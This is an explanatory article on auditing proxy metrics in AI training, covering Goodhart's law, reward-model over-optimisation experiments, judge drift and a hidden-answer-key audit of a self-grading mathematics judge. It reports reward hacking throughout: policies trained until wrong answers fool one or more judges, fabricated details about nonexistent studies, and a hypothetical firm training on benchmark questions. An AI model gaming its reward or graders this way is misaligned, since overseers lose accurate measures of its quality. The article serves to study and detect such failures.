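# Auditing proxy metrics in AI training and evaluation

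## Proxies, targets and drift

A proxy metric is a measurement that stands in for another quantity, the target quantity, which would be too slow, too expensive or impossible to measure directly. AI developers depend on proxies at nearly every stage. They train models against automatic scores, compare them on standard tests and use one language model to grade another's work. These proxies can be badly wrong. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a language model grading answers to school mathematics problems passed 94% of them when 20% were correct. The proxy is the pass rate and the target quantity is the share of correct answers. The gap is the proxy's reading minus the target quantity on a common scale, which here is 74 percentage points.

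Detecting a gap between a proxy and its target requires a second measurement. Ground truth is the best available measurement of the target quantity. For school arithmetic, an answer key provides it almost perfectly, but most targets are harder to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) treats a model's capability as what social scientists call a construct, a theoretical quantity that no one can measure directly, as they could a person's height. Ground truth then means expert judgement, a more careful test, or what happened when people used the system, and each of these has its own errors. Calibration uses a set of cases scored by both the proxy and ground truth to estimate how proxy readings translate into the target quantity.

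### Four common proxies

Developers train a reward model on human preferences, typically by showing people two answers and asking which is better. They then use its score as the training signal for another model. *The Veto Variable* (2026) points out that the second model therefore learns to maximise a model's estimate of human judgement, not the judgement itself.

A model judge (often called LLM-as-a-judge) is a language model that grades a model's outputs in place of a human marker. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language model benchmarks and found that 17.1% used a model judge for at least part of the scoring.

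A benchmark pass rate is the share of a fixed set of test problems that a model solves. Bean and colleagues split a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In the mathematics benchmark GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is a set of grade-school word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the official answer. The pass rate can fail as a proxy for reasoning if the problems represent reasoning poorly or if the matching rule marks a right answer wrong.

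Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is a less direct proxy for its target than the other three, since it measures an input rather than anything the model does. It is also easy to count and to estimate in advance, which helps explain why some laws use it as a trigger.

Graders that return a plain yes or no have two error rates worth keeping apart. The true-positive rate is the share of right answers that the grader accepts, and the false-positive rate is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. *When Web Agents Finish but Still Fail* (2026) contains a small example, in which human annotators and a model judge marked the same 50 answers from web-browsing agents. The annotators found 7 correct and 43 wrong. The judge accepted 6 of the 7, a true-positive rate of 86%, and 1 of the 43, a false-positive rate of 2%. Humans and judge thus passed 7 answers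 each, and the gap in this sample is exactly zero, because one error in each direction cancelled the other. That is partly luck of the mix. On a set where 80% of the answers were correct, a judge with the same two rates would pass about 69%, a reading 11 points too low. (Seven correct answers are far too few to pin down a true-positive rate, so only the arithmetic carries over.)

### Constant gaps and drift

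A proxy that differs from its target by a constant amount does little harm. If a bathroom scale always reads two kilograms heavy, its owner can subtract two. A constant gap also leaves the ranking of outputs unchanged, which matters for training. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) counts a proxy reward as misspecified when it no longer orders outputs as the true objective would.

Drift is a change over time in the relation between the proxy and the target quantity, and it makes earlier corrections inaccurate. Before the training that produced the 94% reading, Zhou's grader passed 72% of answers when 21% were correct, a gap of 51 points. An auditor who kept subtracting that gap would have reported 43% correct after the training, more than double the true figure, and could not have detected the error from the pass rate alone.

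The gap between proxy and target can change without drift. In the web-agent example above, it moved from zero to minus 11 points while both error rates stayed the same. Subtracting a fixed amount fails in this case, but a correction that uses the two error rates still works because the relation between proxy and target is unchanged.

### Where drift comes from

The best-known source of drift is optimisation, where somebody trains or selects the system to score well on the proxy. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes high proxy reward as going together with real quality early in training. Later the model shifts towards outputs that score well without being good, because training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves quality.

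The measuring instrument can also change, since users of model judges regularly replace one version with the next. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) tested the common assumption that newer judges are stricter by having successive versions of three models score the same frozen pool of machine-learning research proposals. The newer Qwen was more lenient, by about a third of a standard deviation. The newer Gemma was stricter on cases built for the test, but on the wider pool the difference was small enough to be chance. The newer Mistral gave the same score to 93% of the proposals, and 59% of the proposals in the top 30% changed.

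Zhang and Yang distinguish three kinds of change that affect calibration differently. If the origin of the scale moves, all scores shift together, and a conversion from old to new will repair them. If the order changes, no conversion of the old scores can show which pairs of proposals swapped places, so someone must score them again. If the judge loses resolution, as Mistral did, there is nothing left to convert and the judge must be dropped. Three version changes are too few to predict the effect of the next one, but they are enough to refute the rule that newer versions score more harshly.

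Such a change may come without notice. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) considers judges that companies use through another firm's online interface, where the provider can update the model or its scoring instructions. A score may then fall because the product got worse or only because the judge changed. The rest of the test set-up also affects the score. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of questions on Indian financial regulation, a strict matching rule marked 101 of one model's answers as failures. A model judge then checked nearly all of them for answers that had failed only because of their format, and 8 failures remained. The judge can also be wrong, so 8 may not be the correct count, but the model was the same under both counts.

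A relation measured on one kind of question may not hold on another. Bean and colleagues give the example of AIME, a mathematics competition that contestants sit without calculators, so its problems use convenient numbers. Success on it would not predict how well a model handles larger numbers. How well a judge works also depends on what it is judging. The Mistral version that failed on research proposals could still tell good from bad in code review. With Gemma, whether the new judge scored higher or lower than the old one depended on the quality of the proposal, so a stronger or weaker batch of submissions would need a different correction.

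Lastly, people may change their minds about what they want to know. Of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review that defined what they were meant to measure, 47.8% used a contested definition, and the reviewers give harmlessness as a typical case. A developer that revises its policy on harmful content changes the target, even if the test and the model stay the same. *Beyond Task Completion* (2026) illustrates how much a definition can matter. It reports six success rates for AI agents, ranging from 40% to 79% under the usual definition of success, which is finishing the task. When agents also had to follow the proper procedure, the rates fell to between 9% and 58%, with one dropping from 68% to 16%.

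### Goodhart's law and its four variants

The idea that a measure deteriorates under pressure is older than machine learning. The British economist Charles Goodhart, writing on monetary policy in 1975, held that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The psychologist Donald Campbell had presented a version of *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976) in 1974. Campbell's law is that the more heavily decisions depend on a quantitative social indicator, the more people will corrupt it, and the more it will distort the processes it is meant to monitor. The wording most people now quote, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from *'Improving ratings'*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern on audit in British universities.

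All of these concern pressure on the proxy. Drift can also occur without such pressure, for example after a silent update to a judge, so Goodhart's law covers only some kinds of drift. Within those kinds, it groups together several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates into four.

**Regressional.** Whoever selects for a high proxy reading selects partly for the target and partly for luck. Suppose a developer trains twenty versions of a model, runs each through a short and noisy test, and keeps the top scorer. The winner is probably good and probably also lucky. Write the proxy as M = G + X, where G is the target and X is independent noise. Let both have mean zero, equal variance and the same distribution, for instance a normal one. Now take a case with M = 4. Nothing distinguishes G from X in the sum, so on average each contributes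 the same amount, and since the two add up to 4, the expected value of G is 2. For normal distributions in general,

E[G | M = m] = m × Var(G) / (Var(G) + Var(X)),

so a test with half the noise variance would give an expected value of about 2.7.

This gap involves no drift, because selection changes which cases the developer looks at but not the relationship between M and G. The gap averages zero over all cases and 2 among cases that score 4, and it did so before any selection. Halving the score therefore still gives the expected target value. Harder selection widens the gap (a case scoring 8 has an expected target value of 4), but the highest-scoring case still has the highest expected target value. This may not hold if the noise has heavier tails, meaning that extreme errors are comparatively common. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) discusses results in which further selection first stops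 helping and then does harm as the tail of the noise grows heavier relative to that of the target.

The online commentary *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that the original law was not about the regressional variant. The objection seems fair, since Goodhart described a relation that collapses and the relation in the regressional variant does not. The variant is still worth including because it appears wherever people select on an imperfect measure, and an auditor who mistakes it for drift will look for a cause that does not exist.

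In the **extremal** variant, a relation that held over the ordinary range can fail at the extremes. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is an anemometer, which may read too low in winds stronger than it was built for. The standard AI example is a reward model, which learns from ordinary answers and then has to score the unusual ones that intensive training produces. *The Veto Variable* describes a 2023 study by Gao, Schulman and Hilton in which the reward model's score kept rising while measured quality peaked and then declined. They measured quality with a second, fixed reward model that stood in for human opinion.

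**Causal.** A proxy may correlate with the target without producing it, in which case acting on the proxy leaves the target unchanged. For example, a teacher who alters students' marks does not improve their learning. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a legal reasoning experiment that fits this pattern. The reward was based on surface features of the answers, and training moved every feature in the intended direction. The proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7, while the true reward stayed around zero.

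In the **adversarial** variant, another party with its own goals acts on the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant place Campbell's law closest to this variant. For example, a company that knows its customers choose between models by a public benchmark might slip the test questions into its training data. The customers' selection would then favour whichever supplier did this most thoroughly, no matter how well the benchmark tracked ability beforehand.

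The four variants often occur together, as Manheim and Garrabrant say. The legal experiment, for instance, is partly extremal, because training pushed the answers up to their length limit. For an auditor, the more useful distinction is between the regressional variant and the other three. An auditor can correct a regressional gap by knowing the noise alone, but needs new ground truth to measure how much the relation between proxy and target has changed.

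### Which way the error runs

Whether a gap does harm depends on its direction and on what the metric is for. If a capability score is too high, someone may rely on a system that can't do the work, while an inflated safety score hides danger. If Zhou's grader had been checking answers for safety instead of correctness, a 94% pass rate against a true rate of 20% would mean that at least 74 of every 100 answers were unsafe but passed.

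Underestimating a model's ability is not always the cautious error. The matching rule that produced 101 failures made a model look worse than it probably was. A customer who rejects the model because of that result loses a useful tool. If an evaluator tests for a dangerous ability with a scoring rule that rejects good answers for their format, they may clear a model that has the ability.

A proxy can also mislead by staying the same while the thing it stands for changes. Once a model solves every problem in a benchmark, later models can't score higher, however much better they are. A judge that gives nearly everything the same mark will barely register an improvement. Training compute can also miss progress if developers learn to get more ability out of the same number of operations, because ability then grows while the compute figure stays the same.

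## Why a reward score keeps rising after quality falls

Reward models are optimised harder than other proxies, because the purpose of training against one is to raise its score. Over-optimisation is training or selection taken so far that the score keeps rising while the target quantity falls. Experiments since 2022 have shown where the fall begins and what delays it.

### Training against a reward model

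The standard procedure, as Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) describe it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, starts from a language model that has already learned to follow instructions. It writes pairs of answers for people to compare, and the developer fits the reward model, usually a language model altered to output a single number r, to their choices. Under the usual assumption, which bears the names of the statisticians Bradley and Terry, people prefer answer 1 to answer 2 with probability

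P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Fitting the reward model means choosing parameters that make the recorded choices as likely as possible. Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen, and a response that leads by one point has a 73% probability.

Next the developer optimises the policy, the model being trained. The policy answers new prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. People don't rate these new answers. The further the policy moves from its starting point, the more the reward model has to extrapolate.

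The usual measure of this movement is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Write π(y) for the probability that the trained policy gives answer y to a prompt, and π₀(y) for the probability under the starting model. Then

KL = the average of log [π(y) / π₀(y)] over the trained policy's own answers.

KL is zero if the two models behave identically. If a model used to give a particular answer once in a hundred times and now gives it every time, the KL is log 100, or about 4.6 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The most common training objective subtracts β × KL from the reward, so a large β keeps the policy close to where it started.

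### Best-of-n selection

The simplest form of optimisation is best-of-n selection, which involves no training. The model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the one with the highest score. A larger n optimises more strongly for that score.

A short calculation gives the KL. Rank all possible answers by score and let u be an answer's position, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. Selection makes an answer at position u more likely by a factor of n·uⁿ⁻¹. Averaging the logarithm of that factor over the selected answers gives

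KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

or about 3.6 nats for n = 100. As Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) note in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, this is an upper bound. A model that only ever writes one answer does not move at all, however many copies it draws.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives an example in which a small reward model scored answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The highest-scoring of 10 answers was "A sponge", at 0.23. The highest-scoring of 100 was an answer about a tornado, at 0.90.

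### The gold-model experiment

Tracking such errors over many prompts requires knowing the true quality of every answer, and asking people to judge them all would have cost too much. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI therefore replaced people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised a policy against one proxy at a time, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded both the proxy score and the gold score, which they did not use in the optimisation. All the models were from the GPT-3 generation.

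Both scores rose at first, but the gold score then peaked and fell. With d for the square root of KL, and with the gold score set to zero at the start, these formulas fitted the gold score:

- best-of-n: R(d) = d(a − b·d)
- reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(a − b·log d)

The coefficients a and b differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, a describes how fast quality improves at first, and b how fast the reward model's errors reduce that gain. Neither formula is derived from a theory, and the second cannot hold near d = 0, where its slope is infinite. But the best-of-n formula successfully predicted results beyond the data used to choose it. Gao and colleagues chose it after seeing results up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted the gold score up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats.

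### Where the peaks lie

For best-of-n, the slope of the gold curve is a − 2b·d, so the gold score peaks at a²/(4b) when d = a/(2b). For reinforcement learning, the slope is a − b − b·log d, so the gold score peaks at b·exp(a/b − 1) when d = exp(a/b − 1).

Suppose that a = 1 and b = 0.2 for best-of-n, both invented values, and that the proxy score rises by one point per unit of d. Quality peaks at d = 2.5, where the KL divergence is 6.25 nats, which corresponds to n of about 1,400 by the KL formula.

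| d | KL (nats) | n (approx.) | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | 150 | 2.0 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | 1,400 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 3.0 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 4.0 | 0.80 |

The best of 24 million answers is no better here than the best of six, although its proxy score is four times as high. The proxy score keeps rising past the peak in quality, with no change in its trend. The proxy scores measured in Gao and colleagues' experiments also ended up growing roughly linearly with d. A developer who watches only the proxy curve therefore can't tell whether the policy has passed the peak.

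Small changes in b also move the peak a long way. If b were 0.25 in the example, the best n would be about 150 instead of 1,400. In the reinforcement learning formula, b is inside an exponential, so with a = 1, raising b from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the peak from about 20 nats to 7.4.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to the extremal variant of Goodhart's law, since well-behaved regressional noise would only slow its improvement. For instance, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true over the ordinary range of lengths, and keep rewarding length beyond the point where it helps.

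### What moves the peak

Larger reward models gave higher peaks. The coefficients changed smoothly with the logarithm of the number of parameters, and in reinforcement learning *a* stayed nearly constant while *b* fell. More comparisons also helped, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times made no difference, but training on four times as many new ones improved the result substantially.

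The size of the policy had little effect on when quality began to fall. A policy with 6 billion parameters started from better answers and gained less than one with 1.2 billion, but both gold scores peaked at almost the same KL, with almost the same gap between proxy and gold scores. Gao and colleagues tested only these two sizes.

The KL penalty allowed a higher proxy score at a given KL but no measurable gain in the gold score, so in effect it only stopped training earlier. This result may depend on the training settings. KL is also a poor measure for comparing methods, since reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-n, both to reach the peak gold score and to go past it.

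### Methods without a separate reward model

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the policy directly on the human comparisons. The best known, direct preference optimisation (DPO), treats β·log[π(y)/π₀(y)] as the reward of an answer y, so the policy serves as its own reward model. Because these methods have no separate score to exploit, one might hope that they avoid over-optimisation.

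Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, on summarising Reddit posts, using models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters and seven values of β. GPT-4 judged how often the models' summaries beat the dataset's reference summaries. With all three methods, this win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved further from the starting model. Runs with a loose constraint often peaked after a quarter of the training data. The smallest model over-optimised almost at once, and IPO was the method least prone to over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but so did a quadratic in d, so the good fit does not show that their formula is the right one.

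This happens because the comparisons don't constrain the reward of every answer. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain two votes, one preferring the first to the second and one preferring the reverse. The best fit gives those two answers equal reward and leaves the third unconstrained. A policy that splits its answers evenly between the first two fits the votes perfectly, but so does one that almost always gives the third, which nobody has assessed. Training can drift from the first policy to the second without any change in the loss. Consistent with this, Rafailov and colleagues found little relation between the policy's performance and either its training loss or its accuracy at predicting preferences.

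### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple model. The true rewards of all possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of the answers is relevant to any given prompt. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant. The data give no reason to choose any answer outside that group, so the policy can do no better than pick the best one inside it. The expected maximum of N normal draws is at most σ√(2 log N). Separately, a policy that has moved K nats can gain at most σ√(2K). Together these give

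gain ≤ σ·√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Moving much further than log(pM) nats therefore cannot help, however the developer uses the comparisons. If p is 0.01, an invented value, the limit is about 7.6 nats with 100,000 comparisons and 9.9 with a million. That tenfold increase in data raises the maximum gain by only 14%. In best-of-n terms, it supports about ten times as many candidate answers.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold score that best-of-n could reach. With noise-free labels, the predicted growth with √(log M) explained 97% to 99% of the variation, far more than growth with M or √M. With noisy labels, it explained about 95% or 96%. For the smallest proxy, plain log M fitted about as well, so the experiment is stronger evidence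 that returns diminish steeply than that they follow the square-root formula.

The result agrees with the early square-root rise in Gao and colleagues' curves and adds the dependence on data. Its use as a guide to safe training is limited because nobody knows p for a real dataset. The rule can therefore guide how much to raise a KL limit as the data grow, but not where to set it at first. The bound is also only a ceiling, so it explains why quality stops rising, but whether quality then falls depends on the reward model's particular errors. The experiments selected and reweighted answers from a fixed model, with no policy training or human labels.

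### Other shapes of the curve

*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) cites an analysis of selection methods in which quality can rise and then fall, improve steadily, decline immediately, or decline and then recover. Recent training experiments show similar variety.

Wang and colleagues trained policies of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Qwen and Llama families and measured quality with two gold models. Gold reward levelled off but hardly fell, and between 41% and 66% of the final gain in proxy reward had no matching gain in gold reward. They credit the KL penalty for the plateau, since loosening it produced a small decline. Gao and colleagues' result was less favourable to the penalty. Behaviour changed substantially even though the average gold reward stayed nearly flat. Policies trained against a Qwen reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and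 companies in 97% to 100% of tests, up from 83% to 95%. Those trained against a Llama reward model left 67% and 98% of ordinary factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before training.

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) reports the familiar rise and fall in quality in some runs that trained story-writing models against language models acting as judges. With one judge, the policy's gold rating climbed to 803 on an Elo scale, the rating system used in chess, then dropped to 501 by the end of the run. Judges that wrote out their reasoning first agreed with the gold model on existing stories more often than judges that gave only a verdict, but they trained worse policies in seven of eight matched comparisons. The two kinds of judge were also trained differently, so the reasoning may not be the cause. For one judge, a version with 79.2%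 accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%. Accuracy on a fixed set of answers is therefore a weak proxy for how well a reward model withstands optimisation.

The legal reasoning experiment in *Better Call Reward* comes closest to an immediate decline. Accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, while the proxy reward rose.

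### Remedies inside training

Early stopping is the obvious remedy, but it requires knowing where the peak is, which takes some gold measurements. In principle, two are enough to solve for a and b. In the invented best-of-n example, gold scores of 0.8 at d = 1 and 1.2 at d = 2 correctly put the peak at n = 1,400. If noise raised the second score to 1.3, the same calculation would put it at about 62,000. Quality there would be 7% below the peak, which is tolerable in this case, but the error shows why a developer should keep measuring as training goes on.

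A fixed KL limit is no substitute. In the legal experiment, accuracy had already dropped by a third when the logged KL was still below 0.01 nats. Such logs often average KL over tokens, the word fragments a model produces one at a time, so the KL for a whole answer may be much larger. A tighter limit is not always better, either. Raychev and colleagues got their highest gold ratings from the weakest regularisation they tried.

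Retraining the reward model on fresh answers addresses the cause more directly. If a developer covers the distance d in k equal rounds and the coefficients stay the same, the reinforcement learning formula gives a final gold score of d(a − b·log d + b·log k), which is b·d·log k higher than with a single round. Because the gain depends on log k, each further round adds less, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* reports diminishing returns in practice too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update realigned the proxy, but the policy always over-optimised it again within 200 steps. A proxy that also learned from the expert's written comments was more resistant to over-optimisation than one that learned only from the scores.

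Other remedies use pessimism, which *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) describes as assigning a lower reward where the reward model is uncertain. Developers usually estimate uncertainty by training an ensemble of reward models and checking where they disagree. They can then use the lowest score from the ensemble, a rule that *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends to DPO.

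Ensembles help only with errors that their members do not share. If J reward models each have error variance σ² and their errors have an average correlation ρ, the error of their mean score has variance

σ²·(1/J + ρ·(J − 1)/J).

Averaging the scores of five reward models with uncorrelated errors cuts the error variance to a fifth of a single model's. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, averaging five models leaves 60% of the variance, and no number of models brings it below half. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) also proves that the models' scores alone cannot reveal an error common to all of them, because the scores would be the same if an answer's true quality were higher by some amount and every model's error were lower by that amount. Panels of model judges have the same weakness.

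The evidence for pessimism is mixed. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves that pessimism improves on best-of-n in a setting simplified from real language models. In *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a standard worst-case training method reached a lower peak gold score than ordinary reinforcement learning. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that more cautious training on fixed data can make a policy exploit the reward model more in later live training.

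Wang and colleagues compared several remedies in one setting, using separate model judges to measure how often the trained policy beat its starting point. Without any remedy, it won 66.6% of comparisons. The win rate fell to 61.4% when training used the lower of two reward models' scores, and to 60.4% with a length penalty. It rose to 71.4% when the gold reward replaced the proxy reward on a random fifth of the answers, with a penalty where the proxy had scored them too high. Less frequent checks with larger penalties brought almost no improvement. Training on the gold reward means it can no longer serve as a reference check, so the comparison needed other judges.

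### When the gold model is wrong too

The main objection to most of these experiments is that the gold model is itself a proxy. The gap that matters has two parts:

proxy − people's judgement = (proxy − gold) + (gold − people's judgement).

Gao and colleagues measured the first part and acknowledge that their experiment did not cover the second. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a structural weakness that lets water in. The gold model scored that answer 0.55 and the sponge answer 0.48. If a policy finds answers that both the proxy and gold models score too highly, the gold score stays high and the measured loss of quality is too small.

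Raychev and colleagues ran into this problem. At the peak gold rating in one of their settings, 94% of the stories opened with the same line. They also had a different model compare stories from two settings where the gold model had clearly preferred the verdict-only judges' policies. The second model agreed with the gold model in 42 of 80 cases, little better than chance. Errors in the gold model can also exaggerate a problem. Afrin and Shihab show that random noise in a gold score looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models under test, and they propose using two gold measures with independent errors to remove this effect.

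Over-optimisation also occurs without a gold model. *Better Call Reward* used legal questions with known answers. As the proxy reward rose, training turned 141 correct answers into wrong ones and corrected 4 on a held-out set of 320 questions, lowering accuracy by 43 percentage points.

The gold-model experiments are therefore good evidence of how an imperfect copy of a standard fails when a model is optimized against it, and of the benefit of larger reward models and more data. They can't show when people's own ratings would peak. A KL limit taken from one of these experiments has no known relation to the point at which people would start to find another model's answers worse.

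## Auditing a model judge with a hidden answer key

An auditor can measure the gap directly on questions with known answers, instead of relying on a gold model. Zhou compared the mathematics grader's verdicts with an answer key that neither the grader nor the training process used, and found that the grader's 94% pass rate was inflated. Zhou calls this key a hidden anchor.

### The procedure

The judges in this kind of audit are reference-free, meaning that they see a question and a proposed answer but no correct answer to compare it with. The auditor does the following:

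1. Choose questions whose correct answers come from a source independent of the judge, and leave those questions out of training.
2. Keep the answers out of every prompt and every training signal, so that neither the judge nor the model in training can adapt to them.
3. At each stage of training, grade the model's answers twice, once with the judge and once with the key. Record the pass rate, the true accuracy, and the judge's false-positive and true-positive rates.

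Zhou applied this to self-play, in which a model writes answers, grades them and trains on those grades. In each round, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters wrote four answers to each of 128 GSM8K training questions and scored them from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the pass mark. Zhou then used DPO to train the model to prefer passing answers to failing ones for the same question. The audit used the 1,319 questions in the GSM8K test set, with the dataset's official answers as the key. Zhou ran the experiment with three random seeds.

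Zhou also switched off the model's reasoning mode and made it reply in a fixed, short format. This kept accuracy near 20%, which left many wrong answers that training could make more convincing.

### The arithmetic of the gap

Let a be the true accuracy, F the judge's false-positive rate and N its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge passes a share 1 − N of the right answers and a share F of the wrong ones, so

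pass rate = a·(1 − N) + (1 − a)·F.

Subtracting a from both sides gives

gap = (1 − a)·F − a·N.

Accepted wrong answers widen the gap, and rejected right answers narrow it. Since F cannot exceed 1 and N cannot fall below 0,

gap ≤ 1 − a.

Before training, accuracy was 0.209, the false-positive rate 0.651 and the false-negative rate 0.036. The gap was therefore 0.791 × 0.651 − 0.209 × 0.036 = 0.507, which matches the measured pass rate of 0.716 minus the accuracy. After training, the false-positive rate was 0.906 in the run for which Zhou gives full error rates, and the same calculation gives a gap of about 0.72. Averaged over all three runs, the pass rate after training was 0.938, accuracy was 0.202 and the gap was 0.735. That gap is 93% of 0.791, the largest possible at the starting accuracy of 0.209.

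The judge accepted about 96% of right answers both before and after training. Almost all of the change came from how it judged wrong ones.

The bound, which Zhou calls falsifiable, can fail only if a is the accuracy before training and training makes the model less accurate. If a is the current accuracy, the bound cannot fail, because no judge can pass more than 100% of answers. The bound is more useful as a worst case that an auditor can work out in advance than as a claim to test.

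### What caused the rise

Because the same model wrote and graded the answers, training might have made the judge more lenient without changing the answers much. Zhou tested this by having a frozen copy of the original judge grade the answers to a subset of 128 questions. Its false-positive rate still rose from 65% to 89%, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted were shorter on average after training, and they were neatly presented but contained arithmetic mistakes.

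Another control kept the algorithm and the data but rewarded exact matches with the correct answer instead of the judge's approval. The gap moved by less than one point, and accuracy rose by three points. In the matching run that rewarded the judge's approval, the judge's score rose by 14 points and accuracy stayed flat. The inflation therefore came from optimising against the judge, not from this kind of training in general.

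When Zhou repeated the experiment with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model as both policy and judge, the pass rate rose in only three of five runs, from about 65% to between 81% and 86%, while accuracy stayed near 24%. The pass rate did not rise in the other two, so a single run without such a rise is weak evidence that a training recipe is safe.

### Small gaps where accuracy is high

The gap was much smaller when the model got most questions right:

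| Setting | Accuracy before training | Largest possible gap (points) | Gap after training (points) | False-positive rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B model, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 | 73.5 | 90.6% |
| 8B model, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 | 62.0 | 93.0% |
| 4B model, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 | 8.6 | 54.0% |
| 4B model, factual questions (TruthfulQA) | 89.3% | 10.7 | −4.1 | not given |

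A poor judge can still produce a small gap if the model gives few wrong answers. With reasoning on, the judge still accepted more than half of the wrong answers, but the gap was small because there were few of them. If that false-positive rate carried over to questions where the model was right 20% of the time, the gap could reach 43 points. An auditor who records only the gap would miss the high false-positive rate and might approve the judge for harder work.

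Zhou suggests multiplying the false-positive rate measured before training by the share of wrong answers, as an early warning of how far the gap may grow. This product ranked the settings in roughly the right order. For example, a Llama model that started with a false-positive rate of 13% on its own answers showed a weaker effect than the 4B Qwen model, which started at 65%.

### Why a panel of judges did not help

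Zhou also had models from other families, which had taken no part in the training, grade the 4B model's answers. All of them accepted a larger share of its wrong answers after training. The share rose from 48% to 57% for a Llama judge and from 76% to 92% for a Gemma judge. For a Qwen judge with 14 billion parameters, it rose from 57% to 77%.

A panel of the original Qwen judge, the Llama judge and the Gemma judge did little better, even though it passed an answer only if all three accepted it. In its best run, the panel accepted 44% of wrong answers before training and 55% after. The Llama judge alone accepted 57% after training in that run, so adding the other two judges lowered the rate by less than two points. Over the three runs, the panel accepted an average of 65% of wrong answers after training.

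If the judges' mistakes were independent, the panel's false-positive rate would be the product of the three individual rates, 0.906 × 0.568 × 0.918, or 47%. The panel would then have accepted about 497 wrong answers. It accepted 581, or 55%, so the overlap between the judges' errors accounts for only eight percentage points. Most of the problem came from training against one judge, which raised the error rates of all three. Before training, the product of their rates was 24%.

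Zhou's explanation is that every reference-free judge responds to how plausible an answer looks. As an invented example, suppose that half of all wrong answers look convincing, and that each judge accepts 90% of those and 30% of the rest. Each judge then accepts 60% of wrong answers. A panel that requires all three judges to agree would accept 22% of wrong answers if their errors were independent, but it accepts 38% because the same answers tend to fool all three. If training makes every wrong answer look convincing, the panel accepts 73%. Changing the voting rule does not prevent this increase. Under any rule where an extra vote in favour never hurts an answer, the panel accepts more wrong answers when every judge becomes more likely to accept them.

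Putting the panel into the training reward made matters worse and did not improve true accuracy. The policy learned to satisfy all three judges at once, and the share of its wrong answers that they all accepted rose from 41% to 73%. The share accepted by a 14B Qwen judge outside the panel rose from 56% to 85%.

### Making the judge answer first

Telling the judge to solve the problem itself, and to reject the answer if uncertain, left its false-positive rate at 71.9% on the 128-question subset. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one, and counted a pass only if the two matched. The false-positive rate fell to 1.2%, although the judge could see the proposed answer throughout. The same procedure lowered a Llama judge's rate to 3.5%.

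A judge that reaches its own answer independently can accept a wrong one only by making the same mistake. If s is the judge's accuracy on the questions that the policy got wrong, then

F ≤ 1 − s.

The Qwen judge solved about 93% of the problems, so if its verdicts were independent, its false-positive rate could be at most about 7%. The measured rate was 71.9%, about ten times that. Although the judge was told to solve the problem, its verdict must have depended heavily on the answer it had been shown, an effect known as anchoring.

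Zhou credits the improvement to the early commitment alone. But the acceptance rule also changed, from a score the judge chose to a match between two answers, so the comparison does not separate the two effects.

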